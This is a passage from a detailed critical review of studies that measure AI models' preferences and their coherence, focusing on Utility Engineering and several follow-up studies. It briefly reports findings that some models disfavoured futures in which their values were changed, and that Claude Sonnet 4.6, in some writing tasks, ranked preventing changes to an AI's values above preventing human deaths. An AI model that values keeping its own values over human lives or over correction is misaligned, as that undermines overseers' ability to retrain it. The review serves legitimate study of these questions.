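If a model always answers "A", whichever outcome comes first, the Thurstonian fit counts it as indifferent, because averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%. Wang and colleagues' method would count the same model as incoherent. They put the options in a random order on each trial and count cycles in the raw choices, so the model's picks would depend on which option happened to come first, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles.

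Mazeika and colleagues defend the first interpretation. They argue that a model that must reply "A" or "B" cannot express a tie, so it may default to one letter. In their best example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They also found that, across a wide range of models, the utility function predicted held-out choices better if they averaged over both orders before fitting it.

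The better predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Averaging removes position bias from the data whether or not that bias expresses indifference, so it should improve the fit either way. In the car example, the language model could also have a mild preference that its position bias outweighs, as the Bradley-Terry model with a position term assumes.

Trying more sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would help determine whether the model is indifferent. If it had complete preferences, preferred more money to less, and was indifferent between the car and $3,000, it would take the money at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" from, for example, $2,000 to $8,000, indifference couldn't explain its answers. Either its preferences would have a gap, like those of the grant-giver who can't rank the clinic and the fresco, or position bias would be overriding them.

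Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that position bias mainly affects choices between closely matched options. Their models chose between assets described by expected return and risk. Moving an asset to another position could change the value a model attached to it, yet the models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The ranking stayed fairly stable while the strength of preference shifted, so the choice changed only when two assets were nearly tied. However, each asset was described by just two numbers, and it may be easier to stay consistent about those than about things as different as parrots and poverty.

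Wang and colleagues say the source of a cycle doesn't matter because the choices are "incoherent either way". That seems right for anyone who relies on the model's choices, since whoever controls the order of the options can control the result. But this view is less helpful for finding out whether the model has an underlying ranking. It also complicates comparisons between models, because a lower cycle rate could partly reflect a smaller position bias. In their data, the average position bias on question choices was 94 points for models that reason before answering (some only when needed) and 230 for models that don't. On work tasks, the averages were 101 and 417.

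A more direct way to detect indifference is to let models express it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends". When stating their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a similar test of how models value lives in different countries. A four-point scale without a midpoint produced a hierarchy of countries much like the one Mazeika and colleagues had reported. The scores were more uniform when the scale had a neutral fifth point.

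These results make it hard to read every forced choice as a real preference, but they don't show that the choices are arbitrary. A model trained to avoid taking sides could answer "depends" while still leaning consistently one way. Forced choices can reveal that lean, but not whether the model would act on it if it could decline to choose.

### One ranking or several

All of these methods treat inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, can be tested.

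Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured how far seven models fell short of coherence. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than noise around a single ranking could explain. Holding the question's wording and the order of the options fixed did not remove the shortfall, so position bias wasn't the cause.

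This result doesn't fully rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the parrot and the kayak have means of 1.0 and 0.5 and variances of 0.02, while the bicycle has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 4. The formula predicts that the parrot beats the kayak 99% of the time but beats the bicycle only 62% of the time, which violates the condition even though there is a single ranking. The model can't produce a cycle in the true majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in the observed choices of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which selected a male athlete for sacrifice over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

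They suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each coherent by itself, and that the ranking that determines its answer may change from one occasion to the next, as with the base model that imitates three writers who disagree. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings and compared its predictions for held-out pairs with those of a single ranking. The mixture often predicted better, especially on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

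City sizes help show what such a mixture might represent, because the correct ranking is known. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. It came third out of 50 cities in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. The extra rankings look more like persistent confusion about Denver than competing values. Chawla and colleagues also note that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across comparisons, so the number of rankings it finds is uncertain.

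If that interpretation of the car dilemmas is right, a standard measurement could understate how organised a model's preferences are. But a model that switches between rankings doesn't have the single consistent ranking that the claim about emergent preferences requires.

### Choices under changing prices

Economists use a different test, in which an agent repeatedly spends a budget at different prices. Suppose an agent has 10 euros a day for tea and coffee. On Monday, tea costs 1 euro and coffee costs 2, and the agent buys two teas and four coffees. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the agent buys four teas and two coffees.

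Each day, the other day's basket would have cost only 8 euros. The agent's choice on Monday therefore showed that it preferred Monday's basket, and its choice on Tuesday showed the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of baskets. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of spending choices fits a well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP.

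Researchers often measure the size of a violation with Afriat's efficiency index. They shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the largest fraction of the budget at which this happens. In the example it is 0.8, because each basket would have cost 8 euros on the other day. A consistent agent scores 1, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that an inconsistent one can also score 1 if a rejected basket would have cost exactly the budget.

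*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies the index to sets of 25 decisions by a GPT model. Economists have also given this test to many people, which is an advantage. Perfect scores are uncommon, so a coherent chooser can still slip sometimes. In one dataset, which *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP across 50 budgets, though a test with 50 budgets is stricter than one with 25 because it gives more chances for a contradiction.

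The test's meaning is less clear for language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets. A language model's choices, however, can change with the prompt, the model version and the subject. A model that makes consistent choices when buying tea and coffee may still have no consistent ranking of dissimilar things such as kayaks, parrots and poverty.

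### What a good fit leaves open

Even a program that always picks the alphabetically first option could reach 100% held-out accuracy. The held-out pairs are new, but the utility function has usually already scored their outcomes from other pairs. High accuracy therefore shows that the scores predict choices between new pairs of those outcomes, but not that the model would rank a new outcome in a way that makes sense given how it ranks the others.

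Ajayi and colleagues tested this by writing a series of weaker to stronger versions of each outcome and comparing every version with a fixed set of other statements. A stronger version of something good should win at least as often as a weaker one. Knowing how strong a version was helped to predict held-out choices for nearly all the outcomes. But on average, only about 60% of the series had a win rate that never fell from one version to the next. This standard is strict, because one small dip fails a series, but it exposes reversals that ordinary held-out accuracy can miss.

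A good fit also doesn't show that a ranking affects what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose. All 28 rankings that Zhou and Ackerman fitted passed their 85% threshold, but the top-ranked outcomes didn't work reliably as incentives.

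## What did the first large study find?

Most discussion of coherence rising with capability goes back to *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, released it in February 2025 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They found that models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge made choices that were more consistent with a single ranking. The evidence for that correlation is strong. The study provides much less evidence on whether training produced the coherence, because every model it lists had already been through post-training.

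### The models and their order

The 500 outcomes include receiving $10, receiving a horse, spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics, and Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. Each model compared 8,965 pairs of outcomes, about 7% of the possible pairs, and answered each comparison 20 times. Its utilities were fitted to these roughly 179,000 answers.

The main text mentions 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. An appendix to the conference version lists 33, of which 5 are proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) and 28 are open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Mazeika and colleagues used this list for "most experiments", and some results cover fewer models. All 33 are chat models, and the conference version added no base models.

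Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence grows with "scale", but they order the models in their graphs by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to medicine. Accuracy depends on training data and methods as well as size. For example, Gemma 2 2B ranks above Llama 2 13B, which has more than five times as many parameters. Newer models also tend to have more elaborate post-training, so a correlation with MMLU can't separate the effect of capability from that of post-training.

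The answer format could also explain some of the trend among the weakest models. Models answer MMLU questions with a letter from A to D, and the preference questions with A or B. A model that can't reliably match letters to options would do badly on MMLU and also look incoherent, whatever its preferences were. This probably explains little of the trend among the stronger models.

### A better fit to one ranking

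Higher-scoring models were more decisive. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, which means that in a typical pair it picked the same outcome in about 18 of 20 answers. Mazeika and colleagues compared it with a program that answered A or B at random, whose average confidence was 58.7%. (It wasn't 50% because 20 coin flips usually don't split evenly.)

Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models according to the text. The figures for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with this. The conference version gives the logarithm of the cycle probability as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for random answers, or about 2.5% and 33% if the logarithms are base 10. But random answers should produce cycles in only 25% of triples, so the measure seems to differ from a simple count of cycles, and I would not rely on the exact 1% figure.

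The fitted utilities also tended to predict held-out choices more accurately in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of about 0.76. For GPT-4o, they predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for the random program. Zhou and Ackerman later repeated the procedure on seven newer models, using narrower lists of outcomes, and found an average accuracy of 94.4%.

The comparison with the random program shows that GPT-4o's answers aren't pure noise. But stronger models' better fit and lower cycle rate could just mean that they follow much the same ranking as weaker models, only more reliably. Asking a small model each question several hundred times and taking its majority answers would help settle this.

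Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the ranking inside the models. When a model reads an outcome, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained probes to estimate the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, then used those estimates to predict which outcome the model would choose. They show results for three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance for the smallest model and approached that of the ordinary utility fit as the models grew.

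The probe reads each outcome separately, so this result fits the idea that a model scores outcomes individually and then compares the scores. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Any model that understands a description of an asteroid impact probably represents the event as bad for people, and a probe could detect that even if the model chose in some other way. To test whether the scores drive the choices, researchers would have to alter the model's internal numbers and check whether its choices change to match.

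### Gambles, means and open questions

Three further experiments tested whether the utilities were consistent with decision theory. The first used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers measured the gap between the utility a model assigned to each lottery and the lottery's expected utility. The average gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true for uncertain events, such as an upcoming election, where the model had to estimate the probabilities itself.

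This test is more demanding than counting cycles, because a lottery's utility has to fall at a particular point between the utilities of its prizes, and the fitting method doesn't force it to. However, a model that misjudges what a 50% chance means will misplace the lottery even if its preferences are clear. Some of the improvement is therefore probably due to better reasoning about probability.

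The second experiment tested whether models value some states as means to others. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, if Bob works hard for a promotion, he has a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Models with higher MMLU scores came closer to this pattern. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was much worse and did not improve with capability.

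The comparison with unrealistic probabilities shows that the formula doesn't fit just any set of utilities, but a simpler explanation remains possible. People generally praise hard work, and a model that had absorbed that praise without thinking about consequences would also fit the realistic version better than the unrealistic one.

In the third experiment, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility maximisation. The result shows that two ways of asking get similar answers, which makes it less likely that the A-or-B format alone produced the ranking. But the painting question was hypothetical, and a model that named the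 most famous painting in both formats would do well.

### Why the models' rankings converge

The rankings of different models also grew more alike as MMLU scores rose. Mazeika and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' utilities are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They hypothesise that pretraining on overlapping data causes this convergence, but they did not test it. A test would require comparing models trained on different text, or at least checking whether models already agree before post-training. Similar post-training could also cause the convergence, since most developers want a polite, helpful and harmless assistant.

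Some convergence would occur even if no model's values changed. Suppose two models share the same underlying ranking, but independent noise makes up half the variation in each one's fitted utilities. Their utilities will then have a correlation of 0.5, or 0.95 if noise makes up only 5% of the variation. Stronger models answer more consistently, which alone should make their utilities look more alike.

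The hypothesis is also in tension with the paper's larger claim. The February version suggests that models "may spontaneously develop utilities that neither purely mirror training data nor follow simple rewards". The conference version drops this sentence from the corresponding passage, but still says that the values go beyond "simply parroting training biases". If shared pretraining text explains why the rankings agree, then much of their content comes from that text. Their consistency would still count as emergent, because no training target scored it, but the values would not have appeared independently of the data.

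The ranking also seems to depend partly on which character the model is speaking as. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. So one model can produce quite different rankings, as one would expect if post-training makes preferences coherent by settling the model into a single character.

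### What the models rank highly

The rest of the study covers what the models preferred. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models clustered on the political left. Higher-scoring models discounted future money more like people do, with its value falling steeply at first and then levelling off as the delay grew. They were also less favourable to gaining power by coercion and to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this last result doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values, and they changed one model's ranking by fine-tuning it.

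The table shows how strongly the main measures correlate with MMLU scores. Even if the results about what models prefer were all wrong, or all reversed in the next generation of models, that would not affect whether preferences become more coherent.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out choices | 0.76 | Coherence |
| Error in valuing lotteries | −0.87 | Coherence under uncertainty |
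| Error in valuing states as means | −0.56 | Coherence between means and ends |
| Open answers that match the top-ranked option | 0.87 | Agreement between ways of asking |
| Differences between models with similar scores | −0.98 | Possible source of the ranking |
| Favouring coercive power | −0.64 | Content |
| Accepting changes to its own values | −0.64 | Content |

Smoothing makes the −0.98 correlation stronger than it would otherwise be. Each data point covers a model and its four nearest neighbours by MMLU score, so adjacent points share many of the same models.

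### Exchange rates between lives

The most startling claim about content is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. No one asked the model that question. The researchers had it compare different numbers of people from different countries, fitted utilities to its answers, and then fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the number of people, a_X measures how much the utility rises with the number, and b_X is the utility of one person. If a is the same for both countries, the number of Americans equal in utility to one Japanese person is

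N = e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a)

The exponential can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Suppose a is 0.2, the gap between the two values of b is 0.46, and every outcome has a variance of 0.25. The exchange rate is then about 10 to 1, but the model would choose one Japanese person over one American only 74% of the time. If a were 0.4, the same 74% preference would give a rate of about 3 to 1. So a high exchange rate may mean that a model responds weakly to the number of people, rather than that it has a much stronger preference for one group.

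It's also unclear what question the models were answering. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. This is like asking which piece of news is better, and news can be evidence of more than the event it reports. A report that doctors in Sweden have cured 1,000 people of cholera is arguably bad news, because it means Sweden has had an outbreak. Someone could prefer not to hear it without placing a low value on Swedish lives, and would still want the doctors to treat the patients.

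Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The prompts don't specify a baseline, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured might place little value on news of a cure. They report little distortion from this in practice. But even if the baselines match, preferring one piece of news to another doesn't show that a model would let ten people die to save one. To support that stronger reading, researchers would need to give the model a realistic decision, such as how to divide a supply of medicine, and vary only the patients' nationality.

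### Whether forced choice creates the preferences

A person asked to choose between owning a horse and a national carbon tax might find the question absurd, pick one anyway, and never act on the answer. Models might be doing the same. Mazeika and colleagues can reply that arbitrary picks would not fit a ranking, as the random program shows, and that averaging over both orders of the options counts an automatic "A" as indifference. This is evidence against random answers, but weaker evidence against a rule the model uses only for questionnaires, such as choosing whatever sounds better for most people. Such a rule would also produce a very coherent ranking.

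*Randomness, Not Representation* found a hierarchy of countries in GPT-4o's answers when the model had to choose one from each pair. When the model could also answer "No preference", it did so for every pair, in both orders, so all 11 countries got the same score. The paper concludes that models largely construct their answers in response to how researchers ask.

Mazeika and colleagues instead argue that forced choices reveal biases that a model may deny when asked outright, such as valuing one country's people above another's. The neutral answers don't show which interpretation is right, because they could also come from training to avoid taking sides. Still, they make the conference paper's phrase "deeply ingrained biases" seem too strong.

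The neutral answers are weak evidence against the claim about coherence, because a model that is indifferent between all countries still satisfies completeness and transitivity. Its utility function gives every country the same number. The test also covered only one model, on a subject where post-training probably pushes hard towards neutrality. Offering a neutral option across all 500 outcomes would be more informative, as it would show whether the remaining choices still become more coherent with capability.

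### Rewording and changes of task

The checks on wording, language, labels and long software logs all used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They support the stability of those two models' rankings, but they can't show that stability increases with capability. Varying the temperature barely affected the fitted means (correlations above 0.99). The number of answers per question mattered somewhat more, particularly for GPT-4o.

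None of these changes gave the model a different reason to choose, so Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task itself in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with ones made without a writing task. The models could reason at some length before answering. The 50 outcomes were based on the original list.

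The broad ranking was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The overall correlation stayed high because outcomes such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease were at opposite ends of the ranking in every task. The order within a category was less stable, especially for human lives and animals. The high correlations in the original checks could hide similar local changes.

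Exchange rates moved much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this gap must be noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even when the underlying rate is the same. But some of the changes are important. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

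In a separate experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared changes of task with simple rewording. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording and 8 of 150 for temperature. The effect of the task is therefore hard to attribute to the ordinary variability that Mazeika and colleagues had already checked.

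The results suggest that greater capability makes a model more consistent within a task without making its ranking noticeably more stable from one task to another. In the experiment on outcomes, the average change in rank between tasks was almost the same for Claude (2.6 places) as for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model (2.7 places). The change was significant in 33% of Claude's comparisons between tasks, against 12% of Llama's, probably because Claude's answers are less noisy, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect.

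## Does the trend hold on newer models and harder tests?

The models in *Utility Engineering* are now several generations old, and none of them had to act on its choices. Later studies of newer models, some using harder tests, have produced conflicting results. Stronger models still make fewer contradictory choices between broad kinds of question. But when researchers vary one outcome in small steps, even strong models often fail to rank the steps in order, and larger models aren't clearly better at it.

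### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to carry out the option it picked. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranged from 12 to 57, because many of the models score too high on MMLU for it to distinguish between them.

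Two of the experiments measured coherence. In one, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 for each of nine types, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They made another 20 by letting models write about anything they liked and having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that could have prompted each essay. The other experiment used 180 work tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, 20 from each of nine industries. The model picked a task and began work, and the researchers cut it off after 300 tokens, which it couldn't have known in advance.

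On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have a smaller share of triples that formed a cycle, with a correlation of −0.67. If there were no trend, a correlation that strong would occur less than 1% of the time. So Mazeika and colleagues' finding also holds for new models, new options and choices that the models had to act on.

Each set of ten questions contained one of each type, which made the test easier because a model could avoid all cycles just by ranking the ten types. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was also usually over 600 Elo points, which means it would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. Nearly every model liked the questions based on free writing best, and all 20 disliked requests for recommendations. The result shows that stronger models follow a coarse ranking more closely, but it is weak evidence about whether they could rank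 20 questions about relationships.

### Leaving out the models with strong position bias

Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, so some of the cycles are caused by position bias. They therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose position bias was 200 Elo points or more.

| | Models left | Correlation with capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
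| Quora questions, filtered | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 (not significant) |
| Work tasks, filtered | 13 | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.22 (not significant) |

Wang and colleagues concede that a few weak models with strong biases may have inflated the trend on work tasks. They still consider the unfiltered figures more representative, because a preference cycle is incoherent whatever causes it.

That reason applies to anyone who relies on the models' choices, but a test of the claim about emergent preferences has to remove position bias from the data. If a weak model and a strong one had the same ranking and only the weak one had a large position bias, the unfiltered figures would make it look as if capability had produced the ranking.

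Dropping models is a crude way to remove it, though. On work tasks, the filter drops seven models, including five of the eight that score below 25 on the index. Losing most of the low scorers tends to weaken a correlation even when the trend is real. With the 13 remaining models, a measured correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35, so the filtered result doesn't show that the trend is absent either.

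A better approach is to keep every model and correct its choices for position bias. Wang and colleagues did this for preference strength, the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%. If a model's choices were firm but didn't fit any ranking, its fitted scores would lie close together and its strength would be low. Strength rose with capability on both the questions (0.51) and the work tasks (0.55). This is decent evidence that something more than position bias improves, but the rise could reflect either a more coherent ranking or more decisive use of the same one. A more direct test would be to ask each question in both orders and count cycles in the combined answers. This would be cheap, since all the model calls in the study cost about $800.

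The trend held across six alternatives to the main capability index, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.82 for Quora questions and from −0.41 to −0.63 for unfiltered work tasks. But one of the six was release date, which predicted cycles on the Quora questions about as well (−0.69) as the main index did. As with MMLU, the correlation therefore can't separate the effect of capability from that of newer models' more elaborate post-training.

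### Seven versions of ten happy minutes

Ajayi and colleagues built their series of weaker and stronger versions from 100 outcomes on the list of Mazeika and colleagues. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven rungs, with the original in the middle. Ajayi and colleagues give this example in their slides. In each version, a human has the feeling for ten minutes:

1. A faint flicker of contentment.
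2. A slight pleasantness.
3. Mild, low-key happiness.
4. Happiness (the original outcome).
5. Notably strong happiness.
6. Happiness as intense as the happiest moment of their life so far.
7. Happiness more intense than anything they have felt before.

The model compares each rung with 30 fixed alternatives, giving 20 answers per comparison. One alternative is that an alligator is saved from death. If the model prefers higher rungs to lower ones, its chance of choosing the happiness over the alligator's rescue should never fall from one rung to the next. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid it fell twice, from rung 3 to rung 4 and from rung 6 to rung 7.

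With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model produces 3,000 such curves. A model's strict monotonicity is the share of its curves that never fall. Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5% across 16 configurations (some models appear twice, with reasoning on and off) and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher, better one 97.3% of the time.

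A curve can fall without the model's preferences forming a cycle. Suppose a model chooses the happiness over the alligator 90% of the time at rung 6 and 85% of the time at rung 7. The curve fails the test, but the model still prefers rung 7 to rung 6 and both to the alligator. A cycle requires the drop to cross 50%, so that the model prefers rung 6 to the alligator and the alligator to rung 7. Ajayi and colleagues define less strict measures, including one that counts only drops too large to be noise, but their main comparisons between models use the strict one.

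The strict measure also magnifies small differences. If drops occurred independently at each of a curve's six steps, a model that avoided a drop at 92% of steps would pass on only about 60% of curves. GPT-5.4-Mini's 54.1% and GPT-5.4's 41.3% (both without reasoning) would correspond to avoiding a drop at about 90% and 86% of steps.

A flat curve always passes because it never falls. A model produces one if it chooses the alligator every time at every rung. Those choices are coherent, since an agent may value an alligator's life above any ten minutes of happiness, but they barely test the ranking. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose by a statistically significant amount, the lowest share of any configuration. So at least 22% of its curves passed without a clear rise.

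In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the rung number helps to predict choices they had held back. They fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons, then measured how often it gave a higher probability to a held-out answer in which the model had picked the ladder outcome than to one in which it had picked the alternative. The average was 92%, compared with 66% after they shuffled the rung numbers. So models respond to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

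### Language models as authors and judges

The ladders themselves come largely from language models. Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, people marked 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 audited the 146 candidates. To survive, a ladder had to pass three checks:

- GPT-5.5 picked the better rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons.
- It sorted the seven shuffled rungs into exactly the intended order.
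- It did not find strong evidence that several steps changed something besides the intended property.

On the third check, 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones that passed the other two checks, because they thought a ladder should be removed only if there was strong evidence against it. Most of the final 100 may therefore contain steps that change more than one thing.

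In the happiness ladder, for example, rung 4 is a plain sentence from the original list, while its neighbours are longer and more elaborate, and rung 7 adds laughter, tears and an irrepressible smile. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's two drops came at rungs 4 and 7, and the wording may well have caused them. If so, a small dip is weak evidence of incoherence. But a model that prefers rung 7 to rung 6, rung 6 to the alligator and the alligator to rung 7 has incoherent preferences, even if the wording caused the cycle.

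The two models' roles in building the ladders may also bias the comparison. Opus 4.6 wrote most of the text and then got the best score. GPT-5.5's judgment of what counts as better determined which ladders were kept, so those ladders may favor models that share its judgments. A panel of human judges would help, and Ajayi and colleagues propose a study comparing human and model judgments of how distinct the rungs are.

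They also found large differences between subjects. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. They suggest that models are reproducing disagreements in their training text, which would fit the idea that coherence comes from learning human rankings. But there were only four ladders about life and species, one about religion and three about personal freedom, so the differences could easily come from a few oddly written ladders.

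### Reasoning helped one family most

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come from scale, and that reasoning matters more. They tested six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | +17.3 |
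| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | +4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | +2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | −8.8 |

Reasoning has a large effect in the GPT-5.4 family, where the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. With reasoning, the other three models' scores fell by about one point on average. These models started from much higher scores, so they had less room to improve, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid's drop shows that reasoning can also lower a model's score, perhaps by leading it to apply a different principle to each pair.

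Even the gains within the GPT-5.4 family may be partly due to flat curves. With reasoning, fewer of each model's curves rose significantly. For Nano, the share fell from 86.1% to 76.8%, while strict monotonicity more than doubled. With reasoning, the model may more often decide firmly for or against an outcome at all seven rungs, which passes the test without showing that it can order the rungs.

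The evidence on size is weaker. GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, which counts against the simple claim that bigger models are more coherent. But three sizes from one family are too few to rule out a trend. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation, and Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that this makes the smaller model more coherent. If so, comparing sizes within a family would hide a benefit of scale, because the small model inherits some of what the large one learned.

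They also didn't calculate a correlation with any capability index. Wang and colleagues' index scores allow a rough check on three models that appear in both studies. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 on the index and 60.0% on the ladders. GPT-5.4 scored 57 and, with reasoning, 58.6%. Opus 4.6 scored 53 and 80.1%. The two strong models differ by more than 20 points on the ladders, and Llama, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' study, scored about the same as GPT-5.4, one of the strongest. General capability therefore doesn't determine a model's score on the ladders.

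Reasoning complicates the trend in the task choices too. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the 11 models that reason before answering (two of them only when needed) average 42 on the index, and the other 9 average 26. Reasoning could therefore explain some of the fall in cycles as capability rises. The filtered Quora analysis partly tests this, because all six models it removed were non-reasoning ones, leaving 11 reasoning models and 3 others. The correlation was still −0.60, but the weaker rank correlation of −0.43 suggests that a few extreme models account for much of it. Running the same models with reasoning on and off would separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability.

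GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study, has the lowest ladder score, 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The difference may not be due to post-training, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its internal probabilities instead of counting its answers. With probabilities, a curve fails after even a slight drop, such as from 0.612 to 0.611. A chat model answering at temperature 0 tends to repeat itself, which produces many ties, and ties pass.

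The direction of the base model's preferences is also unclear. According to an appendix, its curves trend strongly the wrong way, towards the worse outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which 87.4% of the curves have a significant upward trend. Until someone scores both models the same way, the 10.1% is a poor baseline.

### Portfolios and irrelevant options

Even small models can look almost perfectly coherent when numbers describe the options. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between financial assets without reasoning, and removed position bias before checking for cycles. For 11 of the models, when a model preferred one asset to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third at least 95.7% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time.

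A single formula also described most of the choices well. It gives each asset the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary) and β measures aversion to risk. For the seven open models, this explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly they favoured one asset over the other. Every model was averse to risk, though β varied almost fourfold between them. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β and report that its choices matched both closely, so developers can also train a preference of this sort directly.

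They found much less consistency when they added a third asset that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the choice between the original two. They scored each model on how much the odds between those two changed, with 1 meaning no change. A score of 0.92 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means they shifted by a factor of about 15. Within a model family, the larger model did worse.

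| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |

The stability score penalises models whose choices are more sensitive to differences in value. If one model is four times as sensitive as another, the same small shift in its valuations changes the log-odds of its choices four times as much. Buchanan and Foster estimate that the larger Llama model is about four times as sensitive as the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model about twice as sensitive as its smaller counterpart, which could explain the larger models' lower scores. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, which was slightly less sensitive than GPT-4o mini.

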